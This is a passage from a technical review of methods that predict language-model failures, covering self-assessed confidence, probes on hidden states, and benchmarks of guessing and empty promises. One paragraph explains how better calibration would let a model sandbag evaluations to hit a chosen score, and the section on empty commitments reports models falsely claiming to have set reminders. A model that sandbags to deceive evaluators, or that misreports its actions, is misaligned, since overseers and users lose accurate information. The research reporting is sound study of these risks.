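*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reported higher values for longer answers to academic questions. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.81 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for answers from Gemma 3 27B, but its calibration error was about 0.2 for both. Training a model on roughly 10,000 graded answers from the model being assessed raised AUROC to 0.86 for Llama and 0.81 for Gemma, and cut the calibration error to below 0.04.

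### Predicting success before answering

The second method, P(IK) ("probability that I know"), estimates the chance of success from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output layer, called a head, to the language model. The head takes as input the hidden state at the last token of the question and outputs a probability.

To get training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then trained the head together with the whole model. These are the AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model:

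| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The ranking partly carried over to new tasks, but calibration often did not. On the last-word task, the head trained on trivia gave low scores to almost every question. Its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

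The scores did change when the prompt contained relevant information. P(IK) was 18% for an obscure question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer, although the training data had contained no such articles.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for any model. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only it got right and 0.41 on those that only the second got right. For the second model, the corresponding averages were 0.48 and 0.41. So the scores carried a little information about the particular model.

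Xiao and colleagues repeated this kind of test with larger models and found no advantage in self-prediction. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B, trained to predict Llama's success in the same way, was right 78.2% of the time. These two figures are weak evidence on their own, because Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

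Newer work also finds that P(IK) classifiers transfer only partially to new tasks. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained one for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on one set of science questions and reports some transfer to other subjects and difficulty levels. *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026) used P(IK) to decide which questions a small Llama model could handle without a larger one. After training on general academic questions, the classifier assigned the small model only 21 of 448 graduate-level science questions, and the model got 14 of those right. Assigning so few unfamiliar questions to the small model limits errors but saves little computation.

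### What each method costs

| Method | Answers generated per question | Other model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 1 | none |
| P(True) | 1 | 1 short judgement |
| P(True) with five samples shown | 5 | 1 short judgement |
| Semantic entropy with ten samples | 11, including the main answer | 18 to 90 entailment checks |
| P(IK) | none | 1 pass over the question |

The number of entailment checks depends on how much the answers differ. The program makes nine comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if all ten differ, and it checks each pair in both directions. A small model can do these checks, so for long answers most of the computation goes into generating the samples.

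P(IK) takes little compute to use but a lot to train. A developer who samples 30 answers to each of 10,000 training questions generates 300,000 answers before the first prediction. Semantic entropy, at 10 answers per question, can score 30,000 questions with the same number of answers.

Extra samples do not always improve the prediction. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, P(True) also used the sampled answers, but its AUROC was only 0.698, well below semantic entropy's. In Kapikiran and colleagues' self-evaluation method, the model chose among four sampled answers, judged its choice and could also give weight to "none of the above". Compared with P(True) on a single answer, this raised Ministral's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74 on the medical questions, but lowered GPT-4.1's from 0.71 to 0.63 on questions about common misconceptions.

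## Confidence that a model states in words

The simplest way to get a failure prediction from a language model is to ask it how likely it is to be right. Stated confidence is the probability it gives in reply, in words or digits, such as "85%". This method doesn't require repeated samples of the answer or token probabilities, which some commercial models do not return.

### Asking for a number

To get estimates in advance, Barkan and colleagues showed models a Python programming problem, told them not to solve it, and asked for the percentage chance that they would solve it in a single attempt. They warned the models in the prompt that failing later would be a very serious mistake. They then gave each model the same problem separately and tested its code. To get estimates after the fact, they asked each model, once it had submitted its work, how likely it was that the work had fixed the problem.

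Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, used a plainer prompt that contained only the task and a request for a number between 0 and 1. Because the reply is sampled text and can differ between runs, they asked five times per task and averaged the replies.

Before replying, many newer models write out reasoning that is hidden from the user. Such a model could solve a short programming problem in its hidden reasoning before stating its confidence, so the estimate would no longer be a prediction. Barkan and colleagues therefore switched off hidden reasoning for short problems. They left it on in some runs with longer tasks, which a model cannot complete without running commands.

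The wording of their prompts also varied. In one, they told models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, and in another, that accurate estimates mattered more than success at the task. Models were overconfident with every wording, but the tasks changed along with the prompts, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of wording. Kaddour and colleagues tested it more directly with the bug hunt, which lowered a model's estimates without improving their ranking.

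### Estimates before the attempt

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model's average estimate of its probability of success was higher than the share of tasks it solved. Most models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance.

More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this than less capable ones. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability, and AUROC tended to rise. But AUROC started low in that family, and most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

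Suvarna and colleagues made similar measurements in 2026 on agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. They compared two small models, with 9 billion parameters each, to GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion. These are the results on a benchmark of 100 tasks:

| Model | Success rate | Average estimate | Brier score | Brier score of a constant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
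| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The last column shows the score for giving every task the same estimate, equal to the model's actual success rate. This constant estimate would have scored better than all three models' own estimates, but it requires knowing the success rate first. Most of the difference comes from overconfidence. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence from all of its estimates would improve the Brier scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, roughly the same as the constant estimates' scores. Used as probabilities, the models' estimates contained little information about which tasks a model would solve.

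The estimates did fall when tasks were harder. On a harder benchmark, Qwen's success rate fell by 20 percentage points and its average estimate by about 17, so its overconfidence grew only slightly, from 38 points to 41. The estimates reflected differences between models less well. For one task on the harder benchmark, both Qwen and GLM-5.2 gave an estimate of 88%. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), close to its estimate, while Qwen failed all 32. This is only one task, but it fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that a model predicted its own success no better than another model predicted it.

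### Do models act on their confidence?

A stated probability is more useful if it matches what the model does. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine of the $1 work contracts described earlier, one after another. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, along with the model's decisions, code and the results.

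The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model in the original study could solve and 193 that none could. They adjusted these lists slightly for two models released later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine tasks, with each task either solvable or unsolvable, so each contract had a 50% chance of success. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

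All the models remained overconfident. Their average estimates stayed above 50% even after they had seen themselves fail at about half of the tasks they attempted. But some became much more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts nearly as often as before and made almost no profit.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more, mainly by declining more contracts, even though its AUROC did not improve. Suppose a model accepts only the half of the contracts that it rates highest, and 70% of those succeed. It earns an average of 40 cents per contract accepted, or 20 cents per contract offered. If it kept the same ranking but accepted every contract, it would earn nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also increased their profits mainly by declining more work. Greater capability did not guarantee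 such gains, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

To find out whether the decisions fitted the estimates, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. They allowed the threshold to depend on how much the model had earned so far, and it correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. A threshold also indicates how a model weighs gains against losses. At the threshold $p$, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

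$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

where $w$ is the profit so far and $u$ is the value the model's choices imply for each level of profit. Set $u(0)$ to 0 and $u(1)$ to 1. If a model with no profit yet accepts only when its estimate is above 80%, then $u(-1)$ is −4, so its choices treat losing a dollar as four times as important as gaining one.

Every model was risk-averse in this sense, which partly offset its inflated estimates. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, and that the problem was the estimates.

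The prompt required the model to write its estimate immediately before its decision, in the same reply. The estimate may therefore have influenced the decision, so the match between them is weaker evidence that the estimate reflects a confidence the model would have acted on if it hadn't written the estimate first. Also, either all or none of the original models could solve each task, so a general sense of difficulty was enough to do well.

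*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tests models with a game instead of asking them to state their confidence as a number. The model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. Before the game, the model sees examples of the teammate's answers, marked right or wrong. It has also answered all the questions in an earlier test where it couldn't delegate, so the researchers can check whether it delegates the ones it got wrong.

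Eight of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 improved the team's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short factual questions. Part of the difference comes from the format. When the researchers added answer options to the factual questions, several models that had failed to improve the team's accuracy did improve it. Removing the options from the science questions made most models worse.

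The researchers also measured the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had been right in the earlier test. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship. Most models scored above zero, but the highest score was 0.32. Even that correlation may overstate how much the models use an internal sense of confidence, because surface features such as a question's length can also help predict a wrong answer.

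As with the work contracts, some models had useful confidence but a poor threshold for acting on it. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. The pattern was similar when the model had no teammate and could skip a question instead.

More accurate confidence would also make some harmful behaviour more effective. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where a failed step can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict its failures is more dangerous. Accurate confidence would also help a model sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below its true ability on a test. Suppose a model wants to score 40 on a test of 100 tasks. It can solve 60 but estimates that it can solve 80, including those 60. If it attempts a random 40 of the 80 and fails the rest on purpose, it will score only about 30. Barkan and colleagues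 argue that current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice, but that calibration could improve quickly.

### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment tested whether a model's estimates improve as it learns more about a task. It used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in existing code. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

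All ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, were overconfident. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while every Claude Sonnet model became more so. The ranking was clearly better after submission than after the first tool call for only four models, all from OpenAI.

The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting level. Their estimates initially rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, which improved the ranking. But the estimates on tasks they would fail kept rising, and this later erased the difference. Several Sonnet models ranked their attempts much better when prompted to judge them after submitting the work, so it may matter whether the model is judging finished work or its own progress.

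The four configurations with hidden reasoning that the researchers tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did about as well as the others or worse in both calibration and ranking. The researchers had also expected these models to do better, because training in reasoning might teach them to notice and correct mistakes.

Suvarna and colleagues tested whether models could recognise a successful attempt once it was finished. They collected 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. A model read the log of each attempt, wrote a short analysis and gave a score between 0 and 1 for whether it had succeeded. The attempt with the highest score became the final answer. Because the model was choosing between attempts at the same task, judging how difficult the task was could not help it choose.

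On the easier benchmark, picking one of Qwen's attempts at random would yield a success 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would pick a successful attempt 85% of the time. Qwen did so 54% of the time when judging its own attempts, and GLM-5.2 did so 65% of the time when judging the same ones. On one task from the harder benchmark, Qwen succeeded in only one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. Before attempting the task, it had estimated an 18% chance of success, which was closer to its actual success rate.

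### Comparison with people

Barkan and colleagues tested only models, because having people do long coding tasks would have been expensive. For a human comparison, they cite a study by Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), which asked people and language models for their confidence before and after they answered trivia questions and interpreted hand-drawn pictures. The models' confidence was usually at least as accurate as people's, and the models' AUROCs were similar to those on the coding tasks. So these models can be weak at predicting their own performance and still be no worse at it than people, at least on short questions.

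They also cite a study by Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), which compared models' confidence on multiple-choice questions with published results on people. The models' calibration depended less on question difficulty than people's did. In both studies, many models were more overconfident after answering than before, which fits the rising estimates of the Sonnet models.

The average person's calibration may be too low a standard for a system that makes high-stakes decisions. Barkan and colleagues cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated but a small minority are quite well calibrated, and suggest comparing models with that minority.

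### How often current models guess

The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments date from late 2025. For current models, there is a related measure of whether they abstain when they don't have the right answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, used difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

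$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for OpenAI's models and from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for the other models.

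| Model | Guessing rate, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can know a lot and still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. The large differences between companies suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train their models.

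A model with a low guessing rate can still give unreliable answers. In late 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a guessing rate of 26%. From these figures, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions and Haiku to about 22%. Haiku abstained far more often, but when it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5 (58% of its answers compared with 56%, leaving aside partially correct answers).

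The guessing rate also does not measure calibration, because the models give no probabilities. The prompt sets no confidence threshold for answering, so one model may answer when it has a 30% chance of being right and another only at 80%. A model that always abstained would have a guessing rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues therefore also report an index that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer. On this index, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%, the same break-even point as for the $1 contracts.

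### Promises that an agent cannot keep

Sometimes failure is certain before any work begins. A chatbot that cannot run again until the user writes will fail to keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry out. Predicting this kind of failure requires only a list of what the agent can do, not an estimate of its skill or the task's difficulty.

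They wrote or collected 293 requests, such as reminding the user about the rent or reporting when a software test finishes. They gave these to four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, first without any tools or information about the setup. In 37.2% of the replies, the model promised something it had no way to do, and in another 8.7% it claimed to have already done something it hadn't, such as setting a reminder. Together, these failures made up 45.9% of the replies. In 41.2%, the model correctly explained that it could not do what the user had asked, or told the user how to get it done.

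GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies. This comparison is less certain because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. It tended to count too many replies as failures. After correcting for these false alarms, Tang and colleagues estimated that the small models' failure rate was at least 31.5%.

They then tried three remedies. The first added a few sentences to the prompt saying what the agent could and could not do after its reply. The second added instructions never to promise a later action without scheduling it, and to say so plainly if no tool could do what the user wanted. The third used an automatic checker to flag bad replies, which the model then had to rewrite. The table gives the small models' failure rates and the change in how often they refused requests they could have carried out.

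| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduling tool | Change in needless refusals, with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Facts about the setup | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Facts and instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

When the model had no tools, telling it the facts about its setup prevented nearly half of the failures, so many of the false promises came from missing that information. When it had a scheduling tool, telling it the facts made no difference. In some of the remaining failures, the model promised a reminder that it could have scheduled but didn't, even though it knew the tool existed.

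Checking and rewriting replies had the lowest failure rates, but the same checker flagged the original replies and scored the rewritten ones, so both figures leave out any failures it missed. Rewriting a reply also doesn't change the agent's tool calls, so the user learns that the agent has not set a reminder but still does not get one.

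## Probes that read correctness from internal states

A model's hidden states may contain signs of a coming failure that are missing from its stated confidence. A simple way to check is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes those states as input. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, so it takes little compute and cannot alter the model's answers. Kadavath and colleagues instead trained their P(IK) head together with the whole language model.

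### The recipe

To build a probe, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers and saves one hidden state $h$ for each. The label $y$ is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Logistic regression then finds a weight for every number in the hidden state, and the estimated probability of a correct answer is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Training chooses them to minimise

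$$-\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \ln \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat{p}_i)\,\bigr] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training questions could otherwise fit chance patterns in them. To score a new question, the developer takes the hidden state from the same place and applies the first formula.

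A probe reads the model's hidden state at a chosen layer and token. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) compared layers in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on early layers did poorly, and accuracy levelled off around the middle of the network. The choice of token matters because a hidden state can draw only on its own token and earlier ones. A probe that predicts success in advance therefore normally uses the end of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole question.

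The label also needs a decision. If a model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, a label from a single attempt is close to a coin toss. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tried several labels, including whether one answer was right, whether the most common of five answers was right, and the share of all attempts that succeeded. (For a share, ordinary linear regression replaces logistic regression.)

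They trained a probe for every combination of layer, token and penalty strength $\alpha$, and kept the one that did best on validation questions. They then rescaled its scores to make them better calibrated and tested the probe once on separate questions. The separate test matters because, for one model on school maths, the selected probe's AUROC was 0.92 on the validation questions but 0.63 on the test questions.

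### Before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler probe than logistic regression. They averaged the hidden states of the questions the model got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and of those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new question's score is its position along that direction:

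$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. This takes little data. Probes worked well with 160 training questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the result from more than 48,000.

They trained the probes on trivia and tested them on other subjects without retraining. One baseline was the model's stated confidence. The other was a classifier that received only a numerical summary of the question's text, computed by a separate model, and learned from the same trivia questions. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

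| Test questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| School maths | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

For the other five models, the text classifier beat the probe on trivia, so good predictions on familiar kinds of question did not require hidden states. The probe did better on new subjects, beating both baselines in 22 of 24 comparisons on the four sets between trivia and school maths.

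None of the six probes scored above 0.60 on school maths. Probes trained on school maths itself did better, so the hidden states contain some information about success there, but along a different direction. The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to each other, which suggests that each reflected features of the questions in its dataset as well as any general signal of correctness.

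Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer. These replies scored lower than wrong answers, even though both were labeled as errors in training. On birth-year questions, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring errors gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The score may therefore measure how familiar the model is with the subject.

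### Difficulty for people and for the model

Like P(IK), a probe might succeed by recognising questions that are hard for any model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on about 4,000 problems from a school maths competition, each with a difficulty score based on students' results. They trained one set of probes to predict this score and another to predict the model's own success rate.

The probes predicted human difficulty more accurately than the model's success rate. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Still, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted which problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail better than the students' difficulty scores did. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer solutions to problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them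 reliably, so the length of its reasoning is a poor guide to whether it will fail.

GPT-OSS-20B can reason at low, medium or high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC, averaged over three maths tests, fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Most of that drop comes from a test of 30 problems, only two of which the model failed at high effort. On the largest test, with 5,000 problems, AUROC was 0.848 at low effort and 0.855 at high effort. The third test, from the school competition, is better evidence for a decline, because it has nearly 3,000 problems and AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69. A decline is plausible because, with more reasoning, the outcome depends more on steps the model has not yet taken.

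The same 30 problems explain why a small neural network seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, averaging 0.76 at high effort. It did worse than the linear probe on the other two tests.

One use for such a score is routing, which means choosing a model for each question. With a probe for every available model, the router picks the model $i$ with the highest

$$\hat{p}_i - \lambda c_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the estimated chance of success, $c_i$ the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ the weight given to cost. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the two models cost 0.05 and 1. If their chances of success are 80% and 90%, the cheap model wins by 0.79 to 0.70. If they are 30% and 70%, the expensive one wins by 0.50 to 0.29.

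On the 5,000 problems, always using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort gave 92.0% accuracy for $40. Probe-based routing among five options gave 92.1% for $12.56, a saving of about 70%. However, always using GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort cost slightly less, $11.78, and gave 91.4% without a probe. Routing with perfect predictions of which models would succeed would have given 95.7% for $6.44, so better predictions could improve both accuracy and cost.

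### While the model reasons

A probe can also read hidden states partway through a solution. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 after the model has written four tokens of reasoning. The best baseline, which combined the length so far with the entropy of the next token, reached 0.59 after eight tokens.

Four tokens are too few for much reasoning, so the probe must get most of its information from the question. Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy half of the problems but only 32% of the hard half. AUROC was lower within each half than across all the problems, at 0.77 for the easy ones and 0.72 for the hard ones. David also stopped every solution at 512 tokens, and more than a third reached that limit, so the probe may partly have learned which solutions would exceed it.

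Single steps are easier to study in arithmetic. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave a model with about 2 billion parameters sums such as 327 + 471 and recorded its hidden state at the equals sign. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. Each was right about 90% of the time. When the two disagreed, the model was probably about to make a mistake. Detectors that compared the two predictions, and others trained directly on right and wrong answers, mostly exceeded 90% accuracy on data where half the answers were wrong.

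The second probe seems to have read the correct total from the network rather than adding the two numbers itself. Other probes could read both numbers almost perfectly at the fifth layer, but the correct total became readable only much later in the network. If the probe were doing the addition, it should have succeeded as soon as both numbers were available. Detectors trained on plain sums also worked on addition steps inside word problems, with about 85% accuracy.

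Long solutions pose a harder problem, because a wrong final answer does not show where the reasoning failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) defined the failing step by experiment. They stopped a solution at many points and had the model continue several times from each. They counted the solution as unrecoverable from the first point where at most 10% of continuations succeeded, provided the same was true at every later point. For example, suppose the model continues eight times from each of six successive points, and 5, 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0 of those continuations succeed. The solution becomes unrecoverable at the fifth point, not the third, because two continuations succeed from the fourth.

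There are three kinds of failure. Some problems are too hard for the model from the start, some solutions become unrecoverable partway through, and some remain recoverable to the end, so another attempt could well succeed.

A probe trained on final answers reached an AUROC of 0.81 for detecting wrong solutions by models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A classifier using only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. With a 50% cut-off, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe missed 47% of the failures that another attempt could fix. It missed 81% of the failures with a point of no return and a similar share of those on problems beyond the model's ability. A user relying on this probe would therefore overlook many of the failures that a retry is least likely to fix.

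Whether a probe scores recoverable solutions higher than those with a point of no return depends on its training. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the success rates of the continuations, using hidden states from the same layers, and it scored the recoverable solutions higher.

Neither kind of training made it possible to find the failing step reliably. Failing steps usually come 70% to 75% of the way through, so the step can be guessed with a simple rule that uses only the solution's length. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat it in one of two versions, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the failing step that length does not provide. The labels are noisy because they rest on only 4 to 16 continuations per point. For about half of the solutions, the hidden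 state meant to represent the last step came from an earlier step.

Finding the step that caused a failure is also hard from the text. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly which step had caused an agent system to fail, answered correctly in 51% of cases for automatically designed systems and 25% for hand-built ones.

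### After the answer

Once a model has finished its answer, a predictor can use the hidden states at every token. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) describe one such predictor, Gnosis, in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* It adds about 5 million parameters to a language model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Gnosis uses the last layer's hidden states and the attention maps, which are tables of how much each token draws on each earlier one. It shrinks both to a fixed size, so the computation it needs hardly grows with the length of the answer. One small network summarises the hidden states, another summarises the attention maps, and a third turns the two summaries into a probability that the answer is correct.

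For each language model, the training data consisted of the model's answers to about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions, graded by a program. For the largest model, which has 20 billion parameters, generating the answers and training Gnosis took about 12 hours on two GPUs and cost about $25. The table shows AUROCs for answers from the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B.

| Predictor | Competition maths | Trivia | Academic subjects |
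|---|---|---|---|
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Probe on the last answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Separate 8-billion-parameter judge | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The gap between the first two rows suggests that reading a single token misses much of the available information. The attention maps helped mainly on long reasoning and added little on trivia. The judge in the last row, a reward model that scores answers by their text, took 930 milliseconds on a long maths solution, compared with 25 for Gnosis.

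Ghasemabadi and Niu state that Gnosis consistently outperforms large external judges, but their results include exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Gnosis at judging Qwen3 1.7B's trivia answers (0.90 against 0.87) and GPT-OSS-20B's answers on maths (0.92 against 0.85) and academic subjects (0.78 against 0.75). The maths test combined competitions of different difficulty, so some of the high maths scores may come from telling hard problems from easy ones.

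Gnosis also worked on unfinished answers, although it was trained only on complete ones. It was nearly as accurate with the first 40% of an answer as with all of it, so a system could use it to stop many failing attempts early. A version trained on Qwen3 1.7B could also judge maths answers from a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model. Ghasemabadi and Niu found that this transfer works best when the two models write in a similar style.

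### What does a probe detect?

A probe with a high AUROC may be detecting something that usually accompanies correct answers, such as whether the model is recalling a fact or making one up, rather than truth itself. A probe that detects recall would score a wrong answer as correct when the model recalls a real association that doesn't answer the question.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but it draws on a strong link between Obama and Chicago in the training data. There is no such link when the model invents a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about.

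To separate associated from unassociated errors, researchers ran 12,293 factual prompts through Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then blocked the flow of information from each prompt's subject, such as a person's name, to the rest of the computation. They classed an error as associated if blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. About 16% of Llama's errors were associated.

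They then trained separate detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Predictor | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last row uses only page views, not the model. Page views nearly matched the probe on unassociated errors, because models tend to invent facts about obscure subjects. On associated errors, the probe still did better than guessing, so the model's hidden states contained some information beyond familiarity, but not enough to detect these errors reliably.

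Average results can hide this weakness because associated errors are rare overall but more common on popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. They made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least popular subjects and about 29% on the most popular. Associated errors overlap with correct answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected these errors for their strong reliance on the subject. But they also resembled correct answers on measures that were not used to select them, such as the size of the hidden states at the subject's name.

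The same overlap made it harder to teach the model to abstain. Llama declined to answer 82% of new unassociated prompts after training on 1,000 errors of that kind, but only 33% of new associated prompts after training on 1,000 associated errors. Training on unassociated errors also led the model to decline 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

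If a direction in the hidden states separates right answers from wrong ones, one might hope to correct an error by moving the hidden state along it. This is called steering. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried it on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions. Just before the model began to answer, they replaced its hidden state $h$ at one layer with

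$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the probe's direction and $\alpha$ sets how far to move. They tested three distances each way, which made 42 combinations of model and distance. None turned a single wrong answer into a right one.

They offer two explanations. The direction may correlate with errors without causing them, so changing it would not change the answer. Or it may affect the answer, but changing it at one layer and one token may be too crude to have an effect. Their experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

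Steering also cannot supply facts that the model never learned, such as the birthdays in the earlier example, because it adds the same $v$ to every question while the missing date varies from person to person.

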